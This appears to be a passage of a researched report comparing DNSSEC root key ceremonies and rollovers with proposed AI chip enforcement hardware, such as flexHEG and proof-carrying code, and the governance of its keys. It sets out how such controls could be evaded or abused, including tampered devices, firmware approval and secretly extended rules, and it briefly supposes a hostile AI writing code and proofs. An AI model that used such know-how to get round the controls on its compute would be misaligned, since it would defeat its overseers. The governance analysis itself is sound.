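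The key gives its holder no power over the resolvers themselves, so ICANN can publish a new key but cannot install it on anyone's machine. The IETF's *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2025) says the reason for trusting a trust anchor "is outside the DNSSEC protocol". A resolver trusts the root key because its operator, or the company that supplied its software, put the key there. The operator can remove it, add a different one or stop checking signatures altogether, and lookups will continue.

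### A key ceremony

PTI keeps copies of the key at two matching sites, in Los Angeles and in Culpeper, Virginia. At each site the key is stored in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that sign data internally so the private key never leaves them unencrypted. According to ICANN, an HSM destroys its contents if someone opens, drops or shakes it.

The sites take turns to host a ceremony, usually four times a year. Each one lasts between three and eight hours and follows a written script:

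1. Verisign has already sent PTI the public halves of the zone signing keys it will use in the coming quarter. PTI's staff confirm the fingerprint of this request with Verisign by another route, such as a telephone call.
2. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together. Two safe controllers then give access to the HSMs and to a set of safe deposit boxes.
3. At least three of the site's seven Crypto Officers unlock their boxes with physical keys and take out the smart cards that activate an HSM. The cards are in numbered, tamper-evident bags, which the participants check against their records.
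4. The staff carry Verisign's request on removable media to a computer with no network connection. The HSM signs the key sets for the quarter.
5. The staff deactivate the HSM, seal the equipment in bags and return it to the safes. They send the signed key sets to Verisign, which checks them against the published root key.

There are nine key sets, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter. Each signature lasts no more than 21 days, so neighbouring signatures overlap. Verisign can therefore run the root zone for a whole quarter without access to the root key.

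Each site has seven Crypto Officers, who come from the wider internet community and cannot be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Another seven outsiders, the Recovery Key Share Holders, help restore the key from a backup after a disaster. The popular story that seven people hold "the keys to the internet" is based on these 21 people. ICANN counts about fifty people who take a direct part in the ceremonies, and each ceremony needs at least a dozen.

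In *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the outside representatives describes the work on the blog of APNIC, the regional address registry for Asia and the Pacific. ICANN's staff do the signing, while the representatives watch every step and check seals and serial numbers. Each ceremony ends with a review of what went wrong, and one review led to a plastic shield that hides the contacts on memory cards. A failed safe lock once delayed a ceremony for two days.

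ICANN livestreams the ceremonies and publishes the recordings. PTI pays an accounting firm independent of PTI, ICANN and Verisign to audit the operation every year, and publishes the report. PTI's management decides how to respond to any problems the auditor finds. Outsiders help carry out the rules and can see whether staff follow them, but a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives writes the practice statement that sets the rules.

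### What a ceremony can prove

Anyone who watches the recording can confirm that enough card holders attended, that the seals were intact and that the HSM signed the keys listed in the script. The sealed bags are also evidence that nobody used the key between ceremonies. That evidence depends on the reliability of the bags, the alarms and the HSM, which a viewer cannot test.

The smart cards provide less protection against insiders than the number of holders suggests. They stay in PTI's building, and IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the same PIN for all of them and prints it. Anyone who could reach three cards and an HSM could use the key. To force the boxes open, PTI's staff would have to get past cameras and armed guards, and they would leave damage and broken seals. The system makes misuse easy to see, but that helps only if someone notices in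 time.

A ceremony also doesn't show that decisions about the contents of the root zone were right. The participants approve Verisign's keys, and Verisign uses those keys for the next quarter to sign records that may not exist yet. If PTI wrongly transferred a country's domain to a new manager mid-quarter, Verisign would sign the new entry and every check from the root key down would succeed.

### Three of seven and five of seven

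Under the practice statement, using the key requires three of a site's seven Crypto Officers, and restoring it from backup requires five of the seven Recovery Key Share Holders. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) set the same thresholds.

The share holders have pieces of the key that decrypts the backup copies in PTI's safes, not pieces of the root key itself. In the standard method for splitting a secret so that five shares are needed to recover it, a computer picks a random polynomial of degree four whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each holder one other point on its curve. Any five points determine the polynomial and reveal the secret, but four points fit every possible secret equally well.

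A high threshold makes it harder for dishonest holders to act, but also harder for honest ones. If each of *n* holders acts independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them act is

P = Σ (from *i* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. Suppose that each holder is available on a given date with probability 0.8 and is corrupt with probability 0.05. With seven holders, the results are:

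| | Three needed | Five needed |
|---|---|---|
| Enough holders are available | 99.5% | 85% |
| Enough holders are corrupt | 0.4% | 0.0006% |

With four ceremonies a year, a threshold of three would leave a ceremony short of people about once in 53 years, and a threshold of five about once in 20 months. This is a good reason to require three people for routine work and five for recovery, which should be rare and can usually wait until another holder is free.

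Requiring only three of the seven Crypto Officers makes collusion much more likely. The chance that at least three of them would be corrupt is about 1 in 266, compared with 1 in 166,000 for five of the share holders. A second site improves availability, because PTI can hold the ceremony there instead, but it also gives an attacker a second group of seven to approach. The chance that at least one of the two groups contains three corrupt officers is about 1 in 133.

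IANA puts the chance of finding a group willing to collude at less than one in a million, assuming that 5 per cent of the people involved are dishonest. Neither threshold achieves this alone, so the calculation must include the staff who control the rooms and safes. An attacker using the normal route needs three Crypto Officers, one controller from each of two pairs, an administrator and a witness. The chance would be about 0.09 in a million if only one person could fill each of the last two roles, and 1.2 in a million, just above IANA's limit, if four people could fill each. The practice statement does not say how many people are available for those two roles, so readers cannot check the claim.

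### When one event affects all the holders

All these figures assume that the holders act independently. If they always acted alike, the threshold would make no difference, as with the Empowered Community's votes, and the chance of a corrupt group would be 5 per cent either way.

Even a small shared risk makes a corrupt group much more likely. Suppose the holders act independently except for a 1 per cent chance that someone, such as a government, gains control over all seven at once. The chance of a corrupt group then rises from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent for a threshold of three, and from 0.0006 to 1 per cent, more than a thousandfold, for a threshold of five. Once shared pressure is the main danger, choosing holders who are exposed to different pressures reduces the risk more than raising the threshold does.

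PTI partly does this by choosing people from separate organisations, so no single employer can instruct them. Its share holders also keep their cards in different parts of the world. But Crypto Officers have to come to the United States to use the key. The representative who wrote for APNIC worried that the American government could keep them out, and suggested considering further sites, perhaps near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. A foreign site would make it harder for one government to stop the ceremonies, but it would do less to prevent seizure, because it would put a copy of the key within reach of another government.

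ICANN slides published by NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group, record that the pandemic prevented community representatives from travelling in 2020 and that the problem continued in 2021. ICANN replaced in-person attendance with remote attendance. Representatives attending by video could not turn the keys to their deposit boxes, so people on site had to take over part of their physical role, which reduced the independence of the ceremonies. Normal ceremonies resumed in 2022.

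In April 2020, PTI also changed its key management policy so that it could sign more key sets in advance if future ceremonies were in doubt. PTI must store the extra signatures securely and release them to Verisign in stages. Executives at both companies have to approve. The practice statement also lets PTI's management depart from normal controls in a disaster if it documents and announces the changes. This flexibility kept the root zone signed during the pandemic. But when the normal threshold cannot be met, the key's safety depends more on the judgment of the organisation that the outside holders are there to check.

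### If the key were lost or stolen

PTI would discover a lost key no later than the next ceremony. Each ceremony takes place at least 33 days before Verisign needs the new signatures, so Verisign could continue without them for that long. PTI aims to produce a replacement key within 48 hours and then give resolver operators at least 30 days to install it. Together these take 32 days, which leaves a margin of one day.

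PTI could not use a lost key to sign an introduction for its replacement, so resolvers would have to get the new key some other way, such as a software update. Resolvers that did not get it in time would stop working. If the key were stolen, both PTI and the thief could use it to introduce a replacement. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has one plan for a compromised key if the Crypto Officers can attend in person and another if they cannot. According to IANA's *Policies and Procedures*, PTI also keeps a plan for transferring its role to a successor if the community ever replaces it.

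### The first replacement, 2017 to 2018

Replacing the root key means changing the trust anchor in every resolver that checks signatures. In the usual method, PTI adds the new key to the root's key set while the old key still signs that set. A resolver that supports automatic updates adds the new key to its trusted keys if the key is still in the set, validly signed, 30 days after the resolver first receives it. The wait gives PTI time to react if someone briefly gains control of the old key and tries to introduce a false successor.

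Some resolvers miss the change. Their operators may have turned off automatic updates, or the resolver software may lack permission to save the new key. These resolvers work normally until the old key stops signing, and then they cannot verify anything.

ICANN planned the first switch for 11 October 2017. Shortly before, some resolvers had begun to report their trusted keys in the queries they sent to root servers, but the reports were confusing. Duane Wessels of Verisign and Roy Arends of ICANN write in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) that some resolvers listed keys the root had never used. Others seemed to have the new key at one moment and only the old one at the next, perhaps because several resolvers shared an internet address.

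ICANN postponed the switch by a year to study the reports. It used the time to contact operators who seemed unprepared and developers who had not added the new key to their software. The Board approved the new date in September 2018, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018), and the switch went ahead on 11 October.

Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption, nowhere near the level at which ICANN would have returned to the old key. APNIC Labs noted that ICANN knew of only two internet providers with outages that the switch might have caused. But Geoff Huston, a researcher at APNIC, wrote in slides published by the ccNSO (2018), "We were lucky this time", although he also credited the publicity effort. Only recently updated software could report its keys, and he worried most about old, forgotten machines.

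### The second replacement, 2024 to 2026

The practice statement schedules a replacement after five years, and ICANN had originally hoped to replace the key every three. The key that took over in 2018 was in use for eight years. The pandemic stopped preparations for its replacement in 2020 and 2021. In 2023, PTI generated a new key but abandoned it because the manufacturer of the HSMs was about to stop supporting them, and the key would have outlasted them. PTI bought HSMs from another supplier and started again.

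| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | PTI generates the new key |
| 11 January 2025 | PTI publishes it in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers with automatic updates begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key replaces the old one for signing |
| 11 January 2027 | PTI is due to revoke the old key |
| 29 April 2027 | PTI is due to delete the old key at a ceremony |

The major changes fall on the 11th of the month because PTI makes them at the start of a quarter's second ten-day slot.

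Before the switch, two ways of measuring readiness gave very different results. By July 2026, Wessels and Arends found from resolvers' own reports to the root servers that more than 95 per cent of the reporting resolvers trusted the new key, nearly the same proportion as at that stage of the first replacement. But this percentage gives a resolver with one user the same weight as one with millions, and it leaves out the many resolvers that send no reports.

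In APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), Huston measured users instead. His team placed online advertisements that made people's devices look up specially constructed names. A resolver that supported the test would answer or return an error depending on which keys it trusted. In April 2026, fewer than 20 per cent of users behind signature-checking resolvers appeared to have resolvers that trusted the new key. Many of the others used resolvers that did not support the test, but even among users whose resolvers seemed to support it, the figure was slightly under half.

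Huston found this result improbable and looked for a fault in the method. The test relies on an error message that also prompts a device to try another resolver, so one person's results can mix answers from several resolvers. When his team added another check, the share of users who appeared to have the new key fell from 17 to 12 per cent. Another 7 per cent appeared not to have it.

The switch took place on schedule at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. ICANN announced on 15 October that it was complete and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages in the first two days. It also described an administrator whose mail servers, running older versions of the Ubuntu operating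 system, could no longer look up signed domains, and a user whose ASUS router recognised only the old key.

This outcome suggests that the resolvers' reports were more reliable. If 7 per cent of users behind signature-checking resolvers had really lacked the new key, millions of people would probably have lost access to most of the internet that weekend. The small number of reported problems is weaker evidence about forgotten machines with few users, because their owners may never trace the fault to the root key.

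About 3.5 per cent of reporting resolvers in July 2026 still trusted the original key from 2010, which ICANN had revoked in 2019. Huston suspects that operating system packages keep reinstalling it. A resolver that trusts an extra key will work normally, but it could accept a forgery signed with that key, which is one reason PTI destroys the private half of old keys. The ASUS router had a more immediate problem because its trust anchor was fixed in its firmware. Its owner had to wait for the manufacturer to update it, as would the owner of an AI chip with a built-in public key.

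PTI can still return to the old key until January 2027, when it revokes that key. It plans to generate the next key on 30 April 2027, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. That replacement will also change the signing algorithm from RSA to the newer ECDSA, and the last RSA root key is due to retire in 2029. Some commenters objected that the plan had no criteria for delaying a stage if something went wrong. In *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), ICANN kept the plan unchanged but promised to publish such criteria.

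## AI chips that enforce safety rules, and who would hold their keys

The operator of a DNS resolver can choose not to trust the root key, but enforcement hardware is designed to deny the owner of an AI chip that choice. The chip would contain public keys that its owner could not change, and it would run only what the holders of the matching private keys had allowed. One design relies on a mathematical proof about each program, and another adds a second processor to monitor the AI chip. Both still need people to write the rules and sign changes to them.

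### Programs that carry their own proofs

MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that powerful hardware should run a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. They borrowed the idea of "proof-carrying code" from a 1998 thesis by George Necula, who had applied it to much simpler properties of software.

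A developer would submit a program together with its proof. A small, trusted program called a proof checker would check each step of the proof, and the hardware would run the developer's program only if every step was valid. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is quick. One checker for general mathematics is only 300 lines long, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Because a correct checker would reject any supposed proof of a false theorem, nobody would have to trust the program's author, and even a hostile AI system could write both the code and the proof.

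Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provable contract" for secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. These contracts could govern drones and DNA synthesis machines as well as AI chips. In their example of a terrorist group trying to make a virus, the AI chips would not run an uncertified design program, and the synthesis machine would not make the DNA without a proof of safety.

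A "provable meta-contract" would control changes to the contracts. It might define a voting procedure for updates or require every contract to obey local law. Tegmark and Omohundro left open who would vote, and wrote that the social design of contracts still needed "enormous work". They wanted people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete, and they ruled out letting AI write the proof checker. They also warned that a small group with too much power becomes a target for persuasion, bribery and blackmail.

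The guarantee can only be as good as the specification. It is fairly easy to state formally that nobody may enter a computer without valid credentials, and much harder to state "don't drive humanity extinct". The plan also calls for a different kind of AI, because Tegmark and Omohundro considered neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, too messy to verify. They wanted AI tools to extract what the networks had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. A proof about a chip applies to a mathematical model of that chip, so it offers no protection against forms of physical tampering that the model leaves out. They listed better models of hardware and tampering among the problems still to solve.

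### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design, usually called flexHEG for short, that does not need a proof for every program. David Dalrymple, a co-author, developed the original concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it.

In this design, the AI chip shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor". All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can read them, sign statements about them or block them. If someone tries to break into the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the private key that identifies the device and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

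The best-developed example is a limit on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of the operations behind a result and sends it with the result to the next chip. The log has a separate entry for each chip so that work isn't counted twice when data moves back and forth. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If the first chip added the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. With separate entries, the system can total the work correctly and sign a statement that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure.

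The owner could use such statements only to show others what the chips had done. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by halting a training run that reaches the limit. But those rules can depend only on what is visible in the computation. As Petrie and colleagues point out, a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the person running it wants to repair them or exploit them.

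### One rule change, from draft to chip

Suppose several governments agree that any training run above 10^26 FLOP must pause for a standard safety test, and may continue only if the model passes. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the study, sketch a basic scheme for approving such a change. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part, explain how a chip would check the approval. Under their arrangements, the new rule would go through six steps:

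1. Officials and engineers draft the rule. They might set the threshold too high or choose a test that a dangerous model can pass. In bad faith, they might write a rule that looks neutral but slows down the type of chip that one rival country uses most.
2. Programmers turn the rule into firmware, the low-level software that runs on the guarantee processor. A bug could block harmless work or let forbidden work through. A programmer could also plant a flaw deliberately and make it look like an ordinary design choice.
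3. Each government on a list of "approvers" reviews the firmware and signs it with its private key. Its staff might sign something they have not understood, or lose control of the key. The government might also refuse to sign until the others give way on an unrelated matter.
4. Data centre operators receive the signed file, over a network or on physical media, and install it. A careless operator might miss the update, and a dishonest one might delay it to keep working under the old rule.
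5. The guarantee processor calculates a fingerprint of the file and checks each signature against the public keys it already holds. It counts each approver once, and accepts the file if it has enough valid signatures and is newer than the installed version. Nobody has any discretion at this point, but the factory that loaded the public keys decided whose signatures would count. It could have loaded a wrong key by accident or added one of its own.
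6. The firmware expires after a set time, perhaps three months. If the approvers have signed neither a new version nor an extension, the device locks or falls back to a restrictive set of rules. The approvers could cause a shutdown by failing to agree in time, or threaten one to get their way.

The check in the fifth step confirms only that the right keys signed the file. As with changes to the root zone, the people holding those keys may not have followed a proper procedure or understood what they were signing.

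In Tegmark and Omohundro's system, the new rule would be a change to the specification, and the hardware would check every program against it. An official could not let a favoured company's program through without a valid proof, or reject a rival's program that had one. But somebody would still have to write the specification, approve the checker and decide which hardware to trust.

### Four powers over the root

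"Controlling the root" of enforcement hardware can therefore mean at least four things, and a safeguard against misuse of one may not protect against misuse of the others.

| Power | What the holder decides | How the holder could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying chips | Which devices are genuine | Certify a chip with a hidden flaw, or exclude a competitor's chips |
| Approving firmware or the proof checker | Which software interprets and enforces the rules | Approve a version that ignores a rule or secretly reports on users |
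| Setting the safety rules | What any chip may run | Write rules that favour one country or company |
| Issuing or withholding permission | Whether a particular chip may run now | Shut down a rival or critic without changing any rule |

Aarne and Petrie would start certification in the factory, with representatives of each major bloc of countries present during production and independent tests of every guarantee processor. Perhaps one in every 1,000 finished devices would also undergo much more extensive tests. At that rate, a single compromised device would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being selected. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, the chance of selecting at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, and with 3,000 it would be about 95 per cent. Sampling therefore protects much better against large-scale cheating than against a theft that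 needs only one compromised device.

Countries that distrust each other's factories could each supply part of the system. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which two rival blocs make separate guarantee processors to the same specification, and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. A hidden flaw in one processor would be of little use without a matching flaw in the other. The blocs would still have to agree on an enclosure to protect the part that compares the outputs.

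The power to approve firmware is the broadest of the four. Firmware with a faulty proof checker could accept false proofs, however carefully people had written the specification. Petrie and Aarne note that a firmware update could also change the list of approvers or the number of signatures needed next time, so a group that reached the threshold once could use an update to exclude everyone else.

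In the basic flexHEG scheme, the governments that sign the firmware also set the rules, because the rules are part of the firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest one way to separate these powers. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number, such as the FLOP limit, within a fixed range. Governments could then make routine changes without reopening the software that enforces all the other rules.

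Unlike a rule, permission can be withheld from a single owner. A chip might need a signed operating licence that expires after a few months. This is more reliable than an order to stop, which the owner could block because they control which messages reach the chip. A location lock similarly requires the chip to exchange signals with a trusted server near enough to show that the chip is in an approved area. If the chip has to identify itself, whoever runs the server can disable it by not replying. Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous requests and servers in several countries to make this harder.

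When several governments share the licensing power, the number that must approve a licence determines how easily a chip can be stopped. If a licence from any one of five governments is enough, a chip stops only when all five refuse, which protects owners from a hostile government. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop the chip, which makes it easier to halt dangerous work but also any other work.

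Licensing can also be used to control firmware. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for compulsory updates, each licence specifies the oldest firmware version the chip may run. The licensing authority can therefore force owners to install an approved update or let them keep running the old version.

### From one owner to a quorum of states

Petrie and colleagues say that the power to set and update the rules could belong to anyone from "simply the owner of the chip up to a quorum of states". They describe how a company that owns its chips could make a binding commitment to follow a rule for a fixed period, with no way to cancel early, and prove to others that it had done so. Two rival companies or governments could each accept the same limit on condition that the other did too, without an outside body making rules for either of them.

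At the other end, Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme requires a signature from every approver. They expect the approvers to be a few major states or blocs, with smaller states perhaps sharing one key. Unanimity makes it hard for one country to use the rules for its own political aims. It also lets the government least worried about a risk block any rule against that risk, and each added approver slows agreement.

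A voting system would avoid the single veto. If a change needs *k* of *n* votes, a state can block it alone only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, for example, a state with four votes could block a change alone, but a state with three could not. Aarne and Petrie say a state needs "at least" *n* − *k* votes, which is one too few. They are still right that major states would fear a coalition against them and would probably bargain for enough votes to have a veto in practice.

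The expiry of old firmware creates another problem. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, every chip could lock, so the scheme lets some of them extend the current version. But they could also use an extension to escape a new rule. A government might publicly sign a stricter version, then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. If extending takes *m* of *n* approvers, then *m* of them can keep the old rules alive, and *n* − *m* + 1 can make the system expire by refusing to sign. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. With three approvers, the choices are:

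| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers who could secretly keep the old rules | Approvers who could force a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key in a separate guarantee processor, which would number every signature and refuse to sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research. Chips could also report which version they are running, but a government could claim to have lost some of its chips and use them where nobody was checking.

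Another protection would be to permanently limit what future rules can require. Dalrymple's original concept included such limits, so that no later update could make chips report on their users. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely in a formal language, then enforce the definitions with software that nobody could update. The people in charge of the rules might also decline to limit their own power.

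A more modest option is a permanent baseline that always allows some computing, such as work on small groups of chips. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline would limit the harm from an abusive authority or a deadlock, but any security flaw in it would also be permanent unless owners chose to install a fix.

### Whether states would accept binding rules

In their work on flexHEG, Aarne and Petrie are not sure that governments should share control of binding rules at all. They think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. Under it, chips would report what they had done, and governments would respond to violations by other means.

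They support this with a simple model of two rival powers. Give the agreement a value of 1 to each side, and let *W* be the value of winning an AI race. Let *d* be the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first side to break the agreement would win if no catastrophe happened. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement as long as

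*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement holds when *p* is below 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent. The result depends heavily on values that nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting than the model suggests.

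The model is more useful for comparing agreements that rely on verification alone with agreements that have binding rules. A government that catches its rival cheating can immediately abandon the limits itself if the agreement relies on verification alone, but under binding rules its own chips still enforce them. A state that had found a way around binding rules would have a higher chance of winning, because it could refuse to sign any change and leave everyone else restricted. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that an agreement without binding rules is also dangerous, since it could collapse suddenly into a race.

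Verification would remove the need for two of the four powers, setting rules inside the chips and licensing their use. Governments would still have to agree on who certifies the chips and who approves the measuring software. A dishonest holder of either of these powers could make a violation look like compliance.

### One authority or several

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a "pause button" that could stop the training of dangerously powerful models. One author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a pause. Their plan includes flexHEG but would start before it is ready. They estimate that flexHEG would take several years, while a licensing system using firmware on existing chips could be ready within a year but would have little resistance to tampering.

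Under the limit on computation proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, a governance body would set the threshold, certify hardware designs and oversee firmware approval. Under their licensing system, a national regulator or treaty body would issue each chip a fixed amount of computing and decide whether to renew it. It could refuse renewal if the chip had moved to a prohibited country, if its owner was on a banned list, or if export rules had changed. They do not insist on a single organisation and mention a group of trusted states as an alternative. But if one treaty body took on both roles, it would hold all four powers.

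Such a body could act quickly in an emergency. It would also be the obvious target for anyone who wanted to control AI development, and it could punish a particular owner under the guise of routine licensing. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss the danger of forged licences and call for secure key management. This would help against outsiders, but the authority's own officials could misuse even a perfectly secure key. They do consider joint control for a related mechanism, which would require several parties to act together to unlock a trained model for release.

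Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, pays much more attention to abuse. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes an international body that would combine flexHEG-style checks with inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The chips would start with only three rules:

- They would keep signed records of training runs above a set size.
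- They would tie the most capable models to certified installations, to prevent unauthorised copying.
- They would check in with an oversight authority at regular intervals, and lose some of their abilities, without shutting down, if they missed a deadline.

Several parties would have to authorise slowing a chip, revoking its licence or restricting its location, so no single government, company or regulator could do so alone. A tamper-evident log would record each action for independent auditors. Rules would lapse unless the responsible bodies renewed them. Civil society organisations would have formal seats, access to the logs and the right to challenge a decision before an independent reviewer. Gomes also wants smaller countries to pool their technical expertise in consortia modelled on the regional internet registries.

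These safeguards mainly cover the use of rules and permissions. Certification would still depend on very few companies, since Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Gomes would require open standards for the checking process, so that no single supplier controlled it, but would let companies patent their own guarantee processors and keep the designs private. This gives manufacturers a reason to invest, but it conflicts with the flexHEG argument that the hardware must be fully open to inspection before rival states could trust it.

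### The hardware in late 2026

Complete flexHEG devices do not yet exist, but many of their parts do. Some chips already run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and some can prove to another computer which software they are running. Intel sells processors with features that customers can activate later through firmware, which Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a precedent for licensing. On such chips, the manufacturer already certifies the device and approves its firmware. An international scheme would have to take those powers from the manufacturer or require the manufacturer to share them.

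Gomes describes several research prototypes that use secure areas inside ordinary processors. One of them, Keyfort, adds a trustworthy clock, secure updates and protection against reverting to old software, with about 750 extra lines of trusted code. Such prototypes solve parts of the update problem, but most systems of this type run on general-purpose processors, and AI models ran about twelve times faster on graphics chips in one set of tests that Gomes cites. In April 2026, Gomes wrote that full control built into the chip was still unavailable on most hardware.

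Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale use by 2027. They thought a project costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version, starting with seals and cameras to reveal tampering and a modified network card to act as the guarantee processor. Building the mechanism into the main chips would take longer. They estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer began work until older chips no longer mattered for the most advanced AI. A manufacturer that began at the end of 2026 would reach that point between about September 2030 and late 2034.

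According to the flexHEG study, dated April 2025, American export rules would probably create demand for the technology. The US government had issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required strict security at some foreign data centres, but withdrew it in May. Legislators have since concentrated on smuggling. Gomes cites a Justice Department case from December 2025 against a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Location checks have become a leading proposal for enforcing the export controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

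The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on whether exported AI chips had reached forbidden destinations. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. Periodic visits by inspectors would count as a security mechanism, so the department could comply without requiring new hardware. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for inspections unless they were random or at short notice. Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December 2026.

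The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, apparently took a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalled that the company's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is workable, so his account is only moderate evidence. It also concerns tracking a chip's location, which is much simpler than judging whether a training run is safe.

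China has objected to the possibility of remote control. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued publicly against building in kill switches. Gomes cites a warning by the researcher Lennart Heim that a remote off-switch could discourage even countries friendly to the United States from using the chips.

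The Chip Security Act would do little to reassure other countries. It would let the US Commerce Department choose the mechanism, and its purpose is to enforce US export controls. A location check could use some of the same parts that flexHEG needs, such as a protected identity key in each chip. But countries that first encountered those parts as a tool of American trade policy might be slow to trust them for other purposes.

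## Whether ICANN's structure could govern AI enforcement hardware

Countries that fear American control of AI chips are making much the same complaint that other governments once made about NTIA and the root zone. The United States settled that complaint in 2016 by leaving the root to a private institution with several checks on it. Anyone who wants to do the same for the keys of enforcement hardware has to accept five premises:

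1. The thing to control is small and technical.
2. An operator can carry out the rules without making them.
3. The people affected can organise themselves into representative bodies.
4. Those bodies can discipline the operator and the people who write the rules.
5. States will accept the result.

All five were at least partly true of the DNS. The first three are partly true of AI chips, and the last two are doubtful.

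### The debate over ICANN as a model for AI

Most arguments about ICANN as a model for AI concern AI governance in general, such as laws, company conduct and access to models. The contributions below do not discuss who should hold the keys to a chip.

In early 2026, Chris McElroy, a marketing consultant who had served in several internet governance working groups, asked readers 21 questions in *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, published on CircleID. In several of the questions, he treated ICANN as a warning. For example, he asked how an AI body could avoid being drawn into content regulation and political disputes, as he thinks ICANN was.

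Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford who once chaired ICANN's organisation for Asia-Pacific internet users, argues in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that ICANN grew out of unusually good conditions. The internet was just becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over the work, and a group of engineers was ready to do it. Domain names also had to be unique, so registries could charge for them, and the fees funded ICANN and open participation in it. People then wanted "one world, one Internet". Mok doubts that any sane person wants one world with one AI, since most governments want more systems to choose from. He would carry over only bottom-up decision-making and the sharing of power, which he finds missing from AI governance.

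Sophia Bekele, the .africa applicant, thought Mok was recommending ICANN and replied on CircleID on 6 March 2026. Mok answered the next day that he had meant the opposite and that "ICANN cannot be a model for AI governance". Her reading had some basis, because Mok had called ICANN "another potential model" in a July 2024 post that she quoted.

By March 2026, Mok and Bekele both opposed copying ICANN, but they still disagreed about its worth. Mok thinks civil society at least had a place in ICANN from the beginning. Bekele wants a new institution that can examine staff conduct as well as board decisions, and that lets developing countries help write its rules.

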